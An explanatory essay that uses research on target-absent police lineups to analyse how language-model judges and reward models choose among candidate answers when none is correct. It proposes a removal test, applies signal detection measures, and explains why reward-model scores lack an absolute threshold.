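# Choosing among candidate answers when none is correct: what target-absent police lineups teach about language-model judges and reward models

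## Lineups without the culprit and candidate sets without a correct answer

In a police lineup, a witness to a crime looks at several people, usually six, and says which of them, if any, committed it. If the police have arrested the wrong man, he and the five others in the lineup are all innocent, so the only right response is to pick nobody. Many witnesses pick somebody anyway, typically the person who looks most like the culprit they remember.

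Suppose a language model has written six wrong solutions to a mathematics problem, and a second model must choose the best. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a prompt for this task. The prompt tells the second model that it is a senior mathematician and that the solutions come from different students, and it requires a whole number between 1 and the number of solutions. No number means "none of these", so the model has to select a wrong solution however careful its analysis, and whoever receives that solution has no sign that all the candidates were wrong.

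Psychologists have studied the witness's problem for about half a century and have tested many remedies. Whether those remedies help a model in the same position is mostly unknown.

### The lineup and its six outcomes

One member of a lineup is the suspect, the person the police think may be guilty. The others are fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. The lineup is target-present if the suspect is guilty and target-absent if not. A witness who picks a filler makes an error, but Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* that this error is fairly harmless because nobody will arrest the filler. Picking an innocent suspect is dangerous because it gives the police a witness against someone they already suspect.

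The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the lineup, and the suspect is either guilty or innocent, so there are six possible outcomes. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (Yang, Burke and Healy, 2025) arranges them in a three-by-two table. The counts below fill in that table for an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues, which Wixted and Mickes (2025) re-analysed in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*. The witnesses saw all six faces at once and were warned that the culprit might not be there.

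| Response | Culprit present (1,390 lineups) | Culprit absent (1,383 lineups) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect | 895 (64%): correct | about 93 (7%): an innocent suspect in danger |
| Picks a filler | 211 (15%): an error the police can recognise | about 467 (34%): an error the police can recognise |
| Picks nobody | 284 (20%): the culprit missed | 823 (60%): correct |

The split in the right-hand column is an estimate. The experiment had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Mickes counted one in six of the 560 wrong picks as identifications of an innocent suspect. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* (2025) uses the same division, specifying that the lineup must have only one suspect and that he must not stand out.

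When police put a suspect in a lineup, they do not yet know whether he is the culprit. Experimenters do know, because they staged the crime (usually on video) and decided whether to include the culprit's photograph. Direct error rates for target-absent lineups therefore come from laboratories, and for real cases there are only estimates. Wixted and Mickes discuss one estimate from a field study of 348 witnesses with the Houston police. A statistical model best fitted the pattern of suspect picks, filler picks and rejections when it assumed that 65% of the lineups contained an innocent suspect. That figure depends on the model's other assumptions, though assuming 50% fitted significantly worse.

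An identification of the suspect is less likely to be correct when more lineups lack the culprit. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* points out that even a confident identification deserves scepticism in a precinct where the suspect is almost never guilty. At the rates in the table, an identification of the suspect would be right about 91% of the time if half of all lineups included the culprit. With the same witnesses and procedure, that would fall to about 84% if only 35% did, which is the Houston estimate.

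### Relative and absolute judgment

The standard explanation for why people pick someone from a lineup of innocents comes from the psychologist Gary Wells. In *Psychology of Lineup Identifications* (1984), he argued that witnesses are prone to relative judgment, which means choosing the member who most resembles the culprit compared with the other members. In absolute judgment, a witness identifies someone only if that person's match to the witness's memory exceeds some cut-off.

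Both kinds of judgment usually lead to the same face when the culprit is present, but they give different answers when he is absent. Somebody in the lineup always looks most like him, so a purely relative process can never produce the answer "none of them", as Wells, Small and colleagues (1998) noted in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*. Their best evidence was an experiment in which removing the culprit's photograph shifted most of his share of the picks to other faces instead of to "none".

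Yang and colleagues describe how modellers have turned these words into rules. Each face gets a score for how strongly it matches memory. An absolute rule compares the highest score with a criterion, while a relative rule compares the gap between the two highest scores with a criterion. Suppose six wrong solutions score 35, 15, 12, 10, 10 and 5 out of 100. An absolute rule with a criterion of 60 rejects all six. A relative rule that requires a lead of 15 points accepts the first solution because it leads by 20, even though the weakness of the others doesn't make it any better. This relative rule can still reject all the candidates when the top two scores are close, whereas a rule that takes the highest score without any criterion always accepts one.

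Relative judgment began as a verbal theory, and critics fairly complain that it is loose. Some versions imply that a witness who fails to recognise the culprit guesses, others that the witness weighs stronger matches against weaker ones. McAdoo and Gronlund (2016), in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, tested the guessing version by having people rank faces instead of picking one. If people only guess after failing to recognise a face, a well-learned face that misses first place should come second no more often than a poorly learned one. Well-learned faces came second more often, which is evidence against guessing. McAdoo and Gronlund also report a rival reading, in which seeing all the faces together makes witnesses more willing to choose by lowering the strength of match they require, without changing the kind of judgment they make.

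### Judges, reward models and best-of-N

A judge, in this field, is a language model working under a prompt that tells it how to score or compare answers. A reward model does similar work by other means. Developers train it, usually on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, to give each answer a single number. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGESTEALER*, give the common training objective, which is to minimise the average of

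−log σ(R(q, a⁺) − R(q, a⁻)).

Here q is the question, a⁺ is the preferred answer, a⁻ is the rejected one, R is the score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't determine which score counts as "good enough".

Models judge answers in three formats. In pointwise judging, the model scores one answer alone. For example, a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the model give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two answers, and some setups allow a tie. In listwise judging, it ranks several answers or picks the best of them, as with the six proofs. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated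 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates its judges in all three formats, with four candidates for listwise judging.

Whether pointwise judging amounts to absolute judgment depends largely on how the scores are used. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge scores each response alone from 0 to 100, where 50 means that the response partly satisfies the requirements. The procedure then selects the response with the highest score, or the earliest one if scores tie. A response that scores 20 wins if its rivals score 15, because the selection step compares the scores with each other and ignores their absolute level.

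Comparing candidates directly can help a judge pick the best one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's pointwise scores were so coarse that 67% of pairs tied, and choosing by them captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking for a direct comparison raised that share from 21% to 61%. Similarly, early advocates of absolute judgment in lineups held that relative judgment need not do harm when the culprit is present. In both fields, the problem arises when the set contains no correct choice.

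Judges grade open-ended answers when people compare one model with another. Reward models supply the feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. Both also select answers, most simply through best-of-N, which generates N answers to a question, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls best-of-N the most prevalent strategy of its type. Best-of-N succeeds only when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*), so it cannot succeed when the set contains no correct answer.

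In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model of about a billion parameters answered school-level word problems, 32 times each. A single answer was right 21% of the time. For 23% of the problems, all 32 answers were wrong, so even a perfect selector would have been right on only 77%. If every problem had been equally hard, only about one set in 1,800 would have lacked a correct answer by chance. The failures are concentrated on the hard problems, where drawing more answers helps least. A stronger model would solve these problems easily, but it too will have questions at the limit of its ability.

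A developer running best-of-N on new questions is in the position of the police. There are no labels showing which answers are correct, as Yano and colleagues note. A benchmark with an answer key is like the laboratory, but some experiments leave out sets with no correct answer, the equivalent of target-absent lineups. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains its selector on sets of 2 to 16 solutions and requires at least one correct solution in each. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) scores selection only on questions with both a correct and an incorrect answer among the 32. This is sensible for measuring ranking, since no ranking can help when every answer is wrong, but it doesn't show what the selector does with such a set.

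### Discriminability and criterion

A chooser can accept wrong candidates because it distinguishes them poorly from right ones, or because it is too ready to choose. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception and memory, measures these two faults separately. Discriminability is how far apart right and wrong candidates lie in the evidence available to the chooser. The criterion is how much evidence the chooser requires before choosing. The two faults need different repairs. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, argues that a model that discriminates poorly needs better training or a better design, while one that discriminates well but expresses confidence badly needs only recalibration.

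Both measures come from two proportions. The hit rate H is how often the chooser says yes when yes is right. The false-alarm rate FA is how often it says yes when yes is wrong. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2

A larger d' means better discriminability. A positive c means a conservative chooser, and a negative c means a liberal one. *Face masks are less effective than sunglasses in masking face identity*, a study of human face memory, uses the same formulas, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to a language model's decisions about when to act.

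The result depends heavily on what counts as a hit. For the witnesses in the table, if a hit is picking anyone from a target-present lineup (80%) and a false alarm is picking anyone from a target-absent one (40%), d' is about 1.07 and c is about −0.29, which makes the group liberal. If a hit is instead picking the culprit (64%) and a false alarm is picking the one innocent suspect (7%), d' rises to 1.86 and c to +0.56, and the same witnesses look conservative. A fitted model that accounts for all six faces puts d' at 1.96. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reverses the sign of c in another way.

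*Beyond Accuracy* studies language models that oversee recommendations, and it defines a hit as correctly rejecting a flawed recommendation. A more negative criterion (c) therefore means the overseer is more willing to reject. Comparing criteria across studies requires first checking how each study defines a hit.

A judge with no reject option picks something from every set, so over whole sets H and FA are both 1, and z(1) is infinite. The face-memory study replaces 1 with 1 − 1/(2n) in such cases, where n is the number of trials. With 100 sets of each kind, both rates become 0.995, which gives a d' of 0 and a c of −2.58. Even if the judge ranks candidates very well, its choices carry no information about whether the set contained a correct answer.

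The number of candidates also matters, because a standard that is safe for one answer may be far too lax for the best of many. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* treats a target-absent lineup of six as six random draws from the distribution of innocent faces, and a target-present one as five such draws plus one from the distribution of culprits. Wixted and Mickes estimated that the witnesses in the table set their lowest criterion 1.41 standard deviations above the average innocent face. One innocent face exceeds that criterion about 8% of the time, and the strongest of six exceeds it about 39% of the time, close to the 40% of witnesses who actually picked someone. If wrong answers were independent draws like these, the strongest of 32 would exceed it 93% of the time. Answers from one model tend to share mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower.

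### How the two situations correspond

No published study seems to have run a full lineup protocol on a model judge. The link between the two fields is an analogy, so each safeguard needs its own test on models before anyone relies on it. Cacioli calls the use of signal detection theory on language models "functional, not literal", and the same caution applies to the pairings below.

| In a lineup | In a candidate set | Where the match is loose |
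|---|---|---|
| Witness | Judge or reward model | A judge can start afresh on every run |
| Memory of the culprit | The question, with the model's knowledge or a reference answer | A judge can work on the question again |
| Culprit | A correct answer | A set may hold several correct answers |
| Suspect | Any candidate | No candidate has a special status |
| Filler | A planted answer known to be wrong | Most sets contain none |
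| Lineup rejection | "No candidate is acceptable" | Many formats do not offer it |

The largest difference between a witness and a model judge is that the witness must rely on memory. A witness cannot see the crime again, and good practice is to test their memory of a suspect only once. A judge can often solve the problem itself, redo a calculation or run code, and some developers train judges to use tools for this purpose. Where checking is easy, it may well help more than any safeguard borrowed from lineups. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) deals with a harder case, research mathematics, where there may be no answer key and the validity of a solution often does not depend on one final answer that a program could compare. A judge that cannot solve the problem is much closer to the witness, because it has only an impression of what a right answer should look like. Lineup findings are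 most likely to apply in such cases.

"Correct" is also better defined in a lineup, because each person in it either committed the crime or did not. Essays and advice can be better or worse without being right or wrong, so someone has to decide what counts as correct before a set of them can be called "target-absent".

Lineups also contain fillers, people the police know to be innocent. Good practice allows only one suspect per lineup, so most wrong picks land on fillers. In an ordinary candidate set, nobody knows in advance that any answer is wrong, so it is more like a lineup in which every member is a suspect. The witnesses in the table made 560 picks from lineups without the culprit, and only about 93 of those would have put an innocent suspect in danger. If they had been choosing among wrong answers instead, users would have received a wrong answer all 560 times.

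## Testing whether a judge will reject a set with no correct answer

The simplest way to test whether a judge can reject a set with no correct answer is to remove the correct answer from a set it handles well and run the judge again. Gary Wells ran the equivalent experiment with witnesses in 1993. His experiment is still a good template for testing a judge, although it proves less about how witnesses decide than he thought.

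### Removing the culprit

Wells staged a crime 200 times, each time for a different witness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, which reports a 2017 lecture in which he described the experiment. He told every witness that the culprit might not be in the lineup and let them pick nobody. A hundred witnesses saw six photographs, one of them the culprit's. The other hundred saw the same lineup without that photograph. Wells put nothing in its place, so these witnesses were choosing among five innocent people. Wells and colleagues give the full results:

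| Choice | Culprit present | Culprit removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 1 | 3% | 6% | +3 |
| Number 2 | 13% | 38% | +25 |
| Number 3 (the culprit) | 54% | – | −54 |
| Number 4 | 3% | 12% | +9 |
| Number 5 | 3% | 7% | +4 |
| Number 6 | 3% | 5% | +2 |
| Nobody | 21% | 32% | +11 |

Wells reasoned that if the 54% who picked the culprit had really recognised him, similar witnesses who saw the lineup without him should notice that he was missing and pick nobody. Another 21% had rejected the lineup even with the culprit in it, so about 75% should have rejected the shorter lineup. Only 32% did. Of the culprit's 54 percentage points, 11 went to "nobody" and 43 went to innocent people, including 25 to Number 2. He had been the most popular wrong choice even with the culprit present, so he was probably the best match among the rest.

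With only a hundred witnesses per lineup, the 11-point rise in rejections has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 23 points, so removing the culprit may have barely changed how often witnesses picked nobody. But the gap between 32% and the predicted 75% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Why the shift does not prove relative judgment

Wells read the result as evidence that witnesses judge relatively, and textbooks and reviews have repeated that reading. Two psychologists who build formal models of lineup decisions, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund, showed in 2015 that the data do not require it. They used WITNESS, a computer simulation that gives each lineup member a score for how well he matches the witness's memory. As Yang and colleagues describe it, WITNESS can mix the two kinds of judgment by picking the best match whenever a weighted sum exceeds a criterion:

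w × (best match) + (1 − w) × (best match − next-best match) > c

The rule is purely absolute when w is 1 and purely relative when w is 0. Clark and Gronlund ran a purely absolute version, which nearly reproduced Wells's numbers.

Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues (2015) explain in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup* how this can happen. Suppose a witness scores each lineup member on how well they match the witness's memory of the culprit, and picks the highest scorer if that score is above 60. The culprit scores 80, number 2 scores 65 and everybody else scores under 50. The witness picks the culprit when he is present and number 2 when he is gone, because 65 is still above 60. This witness compares lineup members with each other only to find the highest score. McAdoo and Gronlund say the witness will choose the next-best member whenever at least two members exceed the criterion and the best one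 is removed.

The prediction of 75% therefore assumes, though Wells did not say so, that nobody who picked the culprit had a second face above the criterion. This assumption can make the prediction too high. Wixted and Mickes modelled the choices of online witnesses, of whom 64% picked the culprit and 20% picked nobody, so Wells's reasoning would predict 84% rejections after the culprit was removed. But the fitted model, which is purely absolute, has a criterion 1.41 standard deviations above the average innocent face, and five innocent faces all fall below that only about 66% of the time. An investigator who ran the removal experiment on witnesses simulated from this model would find 18 points fewer rejections than predicted and might wrongly conclude that the witnesses judged relatively.

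The difficulty goes beyond this one experiment. Gronlund and colleagues report later work with WITNESS in which changes to the weight w and changes to the criterion c largely cancelled out. Even under the settings that most favoured absolute judgment, a 75% relative rule performed almost exactly like a purely absolute one. Records of which lineup member each witness picked will therefore usually be consistent with both relative and absolute judgment.

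Witnesses choose far too readily when the culprit is missing, even after being warned of that possibility. This matters to someone building a judge whatever the cause, but the fix depends on the cause. Raising the judge's threshold for accepting an answer should help if that threshold is too low. A judge that only picks the best candidate has no threshold to raise, so the builder first has to change the question it is given.

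### The removal test for judges

The experiment translates into a procedure that anyone with an answer key can run.

1. Take questions with known answers, generate several candidates for each, and grade them against the key.
2. Build one set per question with exactly one correct candidate in it.
3. Run the judge on each set, with an explicit response meaning that no candidate is acceptable.
4. Delete the correct candidate, renumber the rest, and run the judge again with the same prompt and the same order.
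5. For every set, record the choice before deletion and the choice after it.

Some of these details determine whether the results are valid. If a second correct answer stays in the set, picking it is not an error. This is a common problem with mathematical answers, because a crude grader may accept "0.5" but mark "1/2" wrong. Renumbering matters because a list numbered 1, 2, 4 shows the judge that an answer was removed. If the judge has no reject option in everyday use, it will pick a wrong answer 100% of the time after deletion, because it has no other choice. The auditor should report that figure, then test a version with a reject option.

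A judge is easier to test than a witness in one respect, because it can choose from the full set and then start afresh with the correct candidate removed. Wells had to use two groups of people, so he could compare percentages but could not say what any particular witness would have done with the other lineup. With a judge, each question yields a matched pair of choices, and the pairs are most informative when the judge first picked the correct candidate. If it then rejects the shortened set, it has done what Wells hoped his witnesses would do. If it moves to the candidate it had ranked second, it has repeated the shift to number 2. If its choices mostly go to whichever candidate is now listed first, the cause is more likely a habit of favouring that position.

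The auditor should run two controls. Many judges give different answers on identical input, so the first control is to run some unchanged sets twice and count how many choices change. Deleting the correct answer also makes the set smaller, so the second is to delete a wrong candidate from another copy of each set, leaving the correct one in, to measure how much of the change comes from the smaller size.

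The auditor can also investigate why a judge moves to a runner-up, which Wells's design did not allow, by showing the judge that runner-up alone and asking whether it is correct. If the judge accepts the answer, its criterion is too low or it cannot detect the mistake. If it rejects the answer it picked from the set, the comparison or pressure to pick something influenced its choice. This test is an inference from Clark and Gronlund's argument, and asking about one answer alone may itself change how readily the judge accepts it, so the result only suggests a cause.

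### Exam questions with the right option removed

The closest evidence on models comes from multiple-choice exams. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 language models on questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. When they replaced the correct option with "None of the above", which then became the right answer, average accuracy fell from 74% to 35%. When they replaced a wrong option with the same words, accuracy fell only to 67%. The models therefore went wrong mainly when they needed to choose "None of the above", and much less often when it was just one of the wrong options.

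The drop varied widely among models. DeepSeek-V3 did best, falling from 91% to 66%, while Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80% to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. People also find such questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was correct, a smaller drop than for most of the models.

The subject mattered as much as the model. Accuracy fell by 66% on business ethics and 61% on human ageing, but by only 18% on college mathematics and 20% on high-school mathematics. (The abstract gives lower figures, 48.1% for business ethics and 14.6% for mathematics, without explaining the difference.) Tam and colleagues think this is because a model can solve a mathematics problem first and then notice that its answer is not on the list, whereas in business ethics it has to weigh the options,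 and one will always look best. If that is right, a judge that passes the removal test on mathematics may still fail it on essays or advice, so an auditor needs sets from every kind of question the judge will be used on.

Some of the measured fall may come from bad questions. If the right answer is "a fetus" and someone removes it, "an embryo" is close enough to tempt a well-informed reader. Tam and colleagues wrote rules to exclude such cases but had GPT-4o apply them, and it agreed with human labellers on only 72% of a sample of 200 questions. The wording of the reject option also affected the score. GPT-4o-mini was right 38% of the time when the option was "Answer not found" and 49% when it was a statement that none of the options was correct. Comparisons between two judges should therefore use the same wording for both.

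Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, ran a similar test on 16 models, using 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from university entrance exams that had never been public. Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" reduced accuracy by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exams, relative to each model's accuracy on the original questions. They interpret the loss as a sign of memorisation, because a model that has merely seen a question before will associate it with the words of the correct answer, which the replacement removes. The smaller loss on the private exams fits this interpretation.

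Memorisation can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 66% to 9% on MMLU. A model with no knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased against the reject option, which in signal detection terms is a liberal criterion. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that such models had learned during training that "none of the others" is seldom the right answer. Models trained to reason at length before answering lost less accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-70B fell from 72% to 60% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 89% to 65%, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%.

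In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had people check the models' reasoning by hand as well as their final choices, so the study can show whether the models that failed knew the right answer. They gave five models 300 school-level word problems, each with four numbers to choose from and a fifth option, "Something else". The correct number was always among the four in one condition and never among them in another.

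| Model | Picks the correct number when it is listed | Picks "Something else" when it is not | Reasons correctly when it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 17% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 19% | 77% |
| Gemma 7B | 67% | 2% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 5% | 42% |

When the correct number was missing from the options, GPT-3.5 still worked it out on 80% of the problems but chose "Something else" on only 17%. So on at least 63% of the problems, it found the answer and still failed to reject the list, which better problem-solving ability would not have fixed. Song and colleagues describe models that kept recalculating until the result matched one of the options.

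GPT-4o had no such trouble with the word problems, scoring 98% in contrast to the large drops elsewhere. On a second task, which required deductions from short statements of fact, it correctly chose "Something else" 84% of the time but reasoned correctly only 42% of the time, so at least half of its correct rejections came with faulty reasoning. A model that miscalculates will often reach an answer that is not on the list and then reject the list for the wrong reason, which looks like good judgment in a removal test. On target-present sets, the same kind of error would make the judge reject correct answers, so an auditor who tests only target-absent sets will miss the problem.

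### Is the criterion too low?

An earlier set of experiments comes nearest to Wells's design and also bears on the dispute over causes. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the options in every possible order, which removes lucky guesses and most effects of position. By Wells's reasoning, a model that really recognises the right answer to these questions should reject the other options nearly every time.

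When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option in MMLU questions with "None of the above", GPT-4o chose it on only 60% of the questions and Llama 3 70B on 23%. GPT-4o did about as well when they instead replaced the correct option with meaningless characters and told the model it could respond with "no answer". The smaller GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 33% of the questions in that version.

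Wang and colleagues also showed the models each option alone and asked whether it was correct. GPT-4o rejected 73% of the wrong options from the MMLU questions, and Llama 3 70B rejected only 42%, although both models had picked the right option over these wrong options in every ordering. They propose that a model choosing among options picks the "least incorrect" one without having ruled out the others.

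These results fit Clark and Gronlund's alternative, a low criterion, at least as well as they fit relative judgment. Suppose GPT-4o accepts each wrong option 27% of the time, independently of the rest. It would then accept at least one of three wrong options on about 61% of questions, but it failed to choose "None of the above" on only 40%. For Llama 3 70B, the same calculation gives 93%, against 77% observed. Wrong options from the same question are unlikely to be independent, so the calculated percentages are rough upper figures. Still, both models accepted wrong options one at a time so often that a low criterion would be enough to explain their failures, without any further effect of comparison.

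Wang and colleagues provide further, weaker evidence. In four open models, confidence in the most tempting wrong option was 84% to 99% of confidence in the right one. But they measured confidence in wrong options only when the model had already accepted them, and a model will naturally be fairly confident in what it has just accepted.

### From exams to judging

The results above come from exams, and judging candidate answers is a different task. A candidate answer may be a page of argument rather than the word or number usual in an exam option, which gives the judge more chances to find a mistake but also more material that could mislead it. The wrong candidates in a best-of-N set also come from a model, often one similar to the judge, rather than from a human exam writer, so the judge may share the misunderstanding that produced them. Finally, a developer who needs a correct answer can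 easily write a prompt that asks for the best one, and a judge that picks the best of six wrong answers is then following its instructions.

Some of these differences make a judge more likely to reject a set than its exam scores suggest, and others make it less likely, so exam scores can't reliably predict its rejection rate. The exam studies still show what to look for, especially the gap in Song and colleagues' table between working out the answer and acting on it.

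These results also call for caution because the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The better results of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B suggest that newer reasoning models will reject more of the sets with no correct answer, at least when they can solve the problem themselves. This is a guess about a trend, but the removal test is easy enough to run on whichever judge is in use.

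### Telling a better judge from a more reluctant one

After a judge fails the test, its builder will change something, perhaps by adding a prompt warning that all the options may be wrong, and test it again. Here is an invented example.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Target-present sets** | | |
| Picks the correct answer | 80% | 70% |
| Picks a wrong answer | 10% | 5% |
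| Picks nothing | 10% | 25% |
| **Target-absent sets** | | |
| Picks a wrong answer | 60% | 20% |
| Picks nothing | 40% | 80% |

False acceptances on target-absent sets have fallen by two thirds, but the judge now misses some correct answers that it used to find. It may have become better at telling sets that contain a correct answer from sets that don't, or it may have become less likely to pick any answer at all.

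To separate these, count any pick as a detection, whether or not it is the correct candidate. Before the change the hit rate is 80% + 10% = 90% and the false-alarm rate is 60%. After it they are 75% and 20%. Then

before: d' = z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

after: d' = z(0.75) − z(0.20) = 0.67 + 0.84 = 1.52

The criterion c has also moved, from −0.77 to +0.08, so the judge has become both more discriminating and more conservative. If only the criterion had changed, with d' still at 1.03, a judge that picked something from 20% of target-absent sets would have z(H) = 1.03 − 0.84 = 0.19, a hit rate of about 57%. The changed judge picks something from 75% of target-present sets, so better discrimination accounts for about 18 extra points. Target-absent sets alone would not reveal this gain, because both judges pick something from 20% of them.

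Counting only correct picks as hits gives different values, 0.59 before and 1.37 after, but the same conclusion. This check matters because a change could increase the number of picks on target-present sets by adding wrong ones.

Eyewitness researchers have missed this distinction. Gronlund and colleagues describe four reforms to police lineups whose first studies showed large benefits and no apparent drawback, with an average gain in d' of 0.81. Across all the studies, the average difference in d' was −0.02. Gronlund and colleagues conclude that the reforms mostly make witnesses less willing to identify anyone, which protects innocent suspects but lets more guilty ones go.

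Something similar may have happened when Tam and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none of the above" option. Its accuracy doubled from 29% to 58% when that option was correct, but fell from 64% to 55% when it was wrong. Tam and colleagues note that the original model had avoided the option almost by habit, which helped it whenever the option was wrong. The training removed that habit. Accuracy alone can't show whether the training also improved the model's discrimination, because the wrong answers include both mistaken rejections and picks of a wrong option.

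Small samples add to the risk. If the invented figures came from 100 sets of each kind, with independent runs before and after, the gain of 0.49 in d' would have a standard error of about 0.29 and could easily be luck. With 400 sets of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 0.15, making luck an unlikely explanation. Using the same questions before and after usually makes the comparison more precise, if the analysis accounts for the pairing.

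A single accuracy figure for the whole test would hide all of this and could even reverse the conclusion. If half the sets lack a correct answer, the judge in the example improves from 60% right to 75% right. If only a tenth of them do, it gets worse, from 76% to 71%. Only the proportion of sets without a correct answer differs between the two cases. The auditor chooses that proportion for the test, and it may be very different from the proportion in actual use.

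An audit has to report results for target-present and target-absent sets separately. For target-present sets, it should give the rates of correct picks, wrong picks and rejections, and for target-absent sets, the rates of wrong picks and rejections, with the number of sets used to calculate each rate. It should also give the exact wording of the reject option and explain how the auditor made the target-absent sets, since deleting the correct answer may produce quite different sets from collecting questions that a model always gets wrong. If the auditor used deletion, the report should also include results for the matched pairs. Among the sets where the judge first picked the correct answer, it should state how many the judge rejected once that answer was gone, and in how many it picked the runner-up instead.

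## Giving a reward model a standard below which it accepts nothing

A prompted judge that fails the removal test may be too ready to choose. The failure is more basic for a reward model in a best-of-N system, because one answer always has the highest score. To reject every answer, the developer needs a minimum score, which the usual training method doesn't provide.

### Why the scores have no zero

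Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons between pairs into a strength for each item. For two answers a₁ and a₂ to a question q, it gives

P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = σ(R(q, a₁) − R(q, a₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The training objective shown earlier comes from this formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that only differences in scores matter. Whether two answers score 2 and 1 or −48 and −49, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first answer 73% of the time.

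The amount added to the scores can even vary from prompt to prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves this in one line. Add any amount c(q) to every score for question q, and

[R(q, a₁) + c(q)] − [R(q, a₂) + c(q)] = R(q, a₁) − R(q, a₂).

Every training comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so c(q), which depends only on the prompt, always cancels. A model can score a hopeless answer to one question at 12 and a perfect answer to another at −48, and still fit the data exactly as well as a model with more sensible levels. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this. Zhao concludes that the zero level is "arbitrary for each prompt".

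Real reward models are less erratic than this because one network scores all the prompts, so similar prompts tend to get similar score levels, but the training objective doesn't require this. *WildReward* (2026) points out that filtering out bad answers with a single cut-off requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which conventional reward models often don't produce. Benchmarks rarely reveal the problem, since most check only whether the better of two answers to one prompt gets the higher score.

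A developer can add a standard after training the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a calibration layer for any use that depends on a single score. This is a small extra model that converts a score into the probability that the answer is right. To build it, the developer grades some answers and fits a curve relating their scores to their grades. A single curve for all prompts can correct an offset that the prompts share, but not offsets that differ from prompt to prompt, because a score of 3 may then mean "excellent" for one question and "poor" for another.

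Another way is to train on ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators rate answers singly and also compare them in pairs, then trained reward models on each kind of data. The model that predicted helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairwise choices, and the best model trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. Giving the scores an absolute meaning evidently did little harm to ranking. But ratings are coarse. Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs whose helpfulness ratings were the same. The highest score, 94.1, came from a model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons, but the second stage does nothing to keep the zero point of the scores where the ratings had set it.

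### More candidates, more false acceptances

Suppose the developer has set a cut-off somehow, and a wrong answer still passes it with probability f. If the answers are independent, all N wrong answers in a set fail with probability (1 − f)^N, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f = 0.05, the results are:

| Wrong answers in the set | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
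| Chance that at least one passes | 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |

A check that stops 95% of wrong answers lets at least one through in about four out of five sets of 32 wrong answers. Best-of-N then returns one that passed, because it scores higher than any that failed.

The 81% figure assumes that f is the same for every question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that this type of formula gives an upper limit when the rate varies between questions. Their proof concerns the chance of finding a right answer, but the algebra is the same for wrong ones. If a reward model passes half the wrong answers on one question in ten and none on the rest, f still averages 5%, but only about 10% of sets of 32 contain a wrong answer that passes. The figure is also lower when candidates share the same mistakes.

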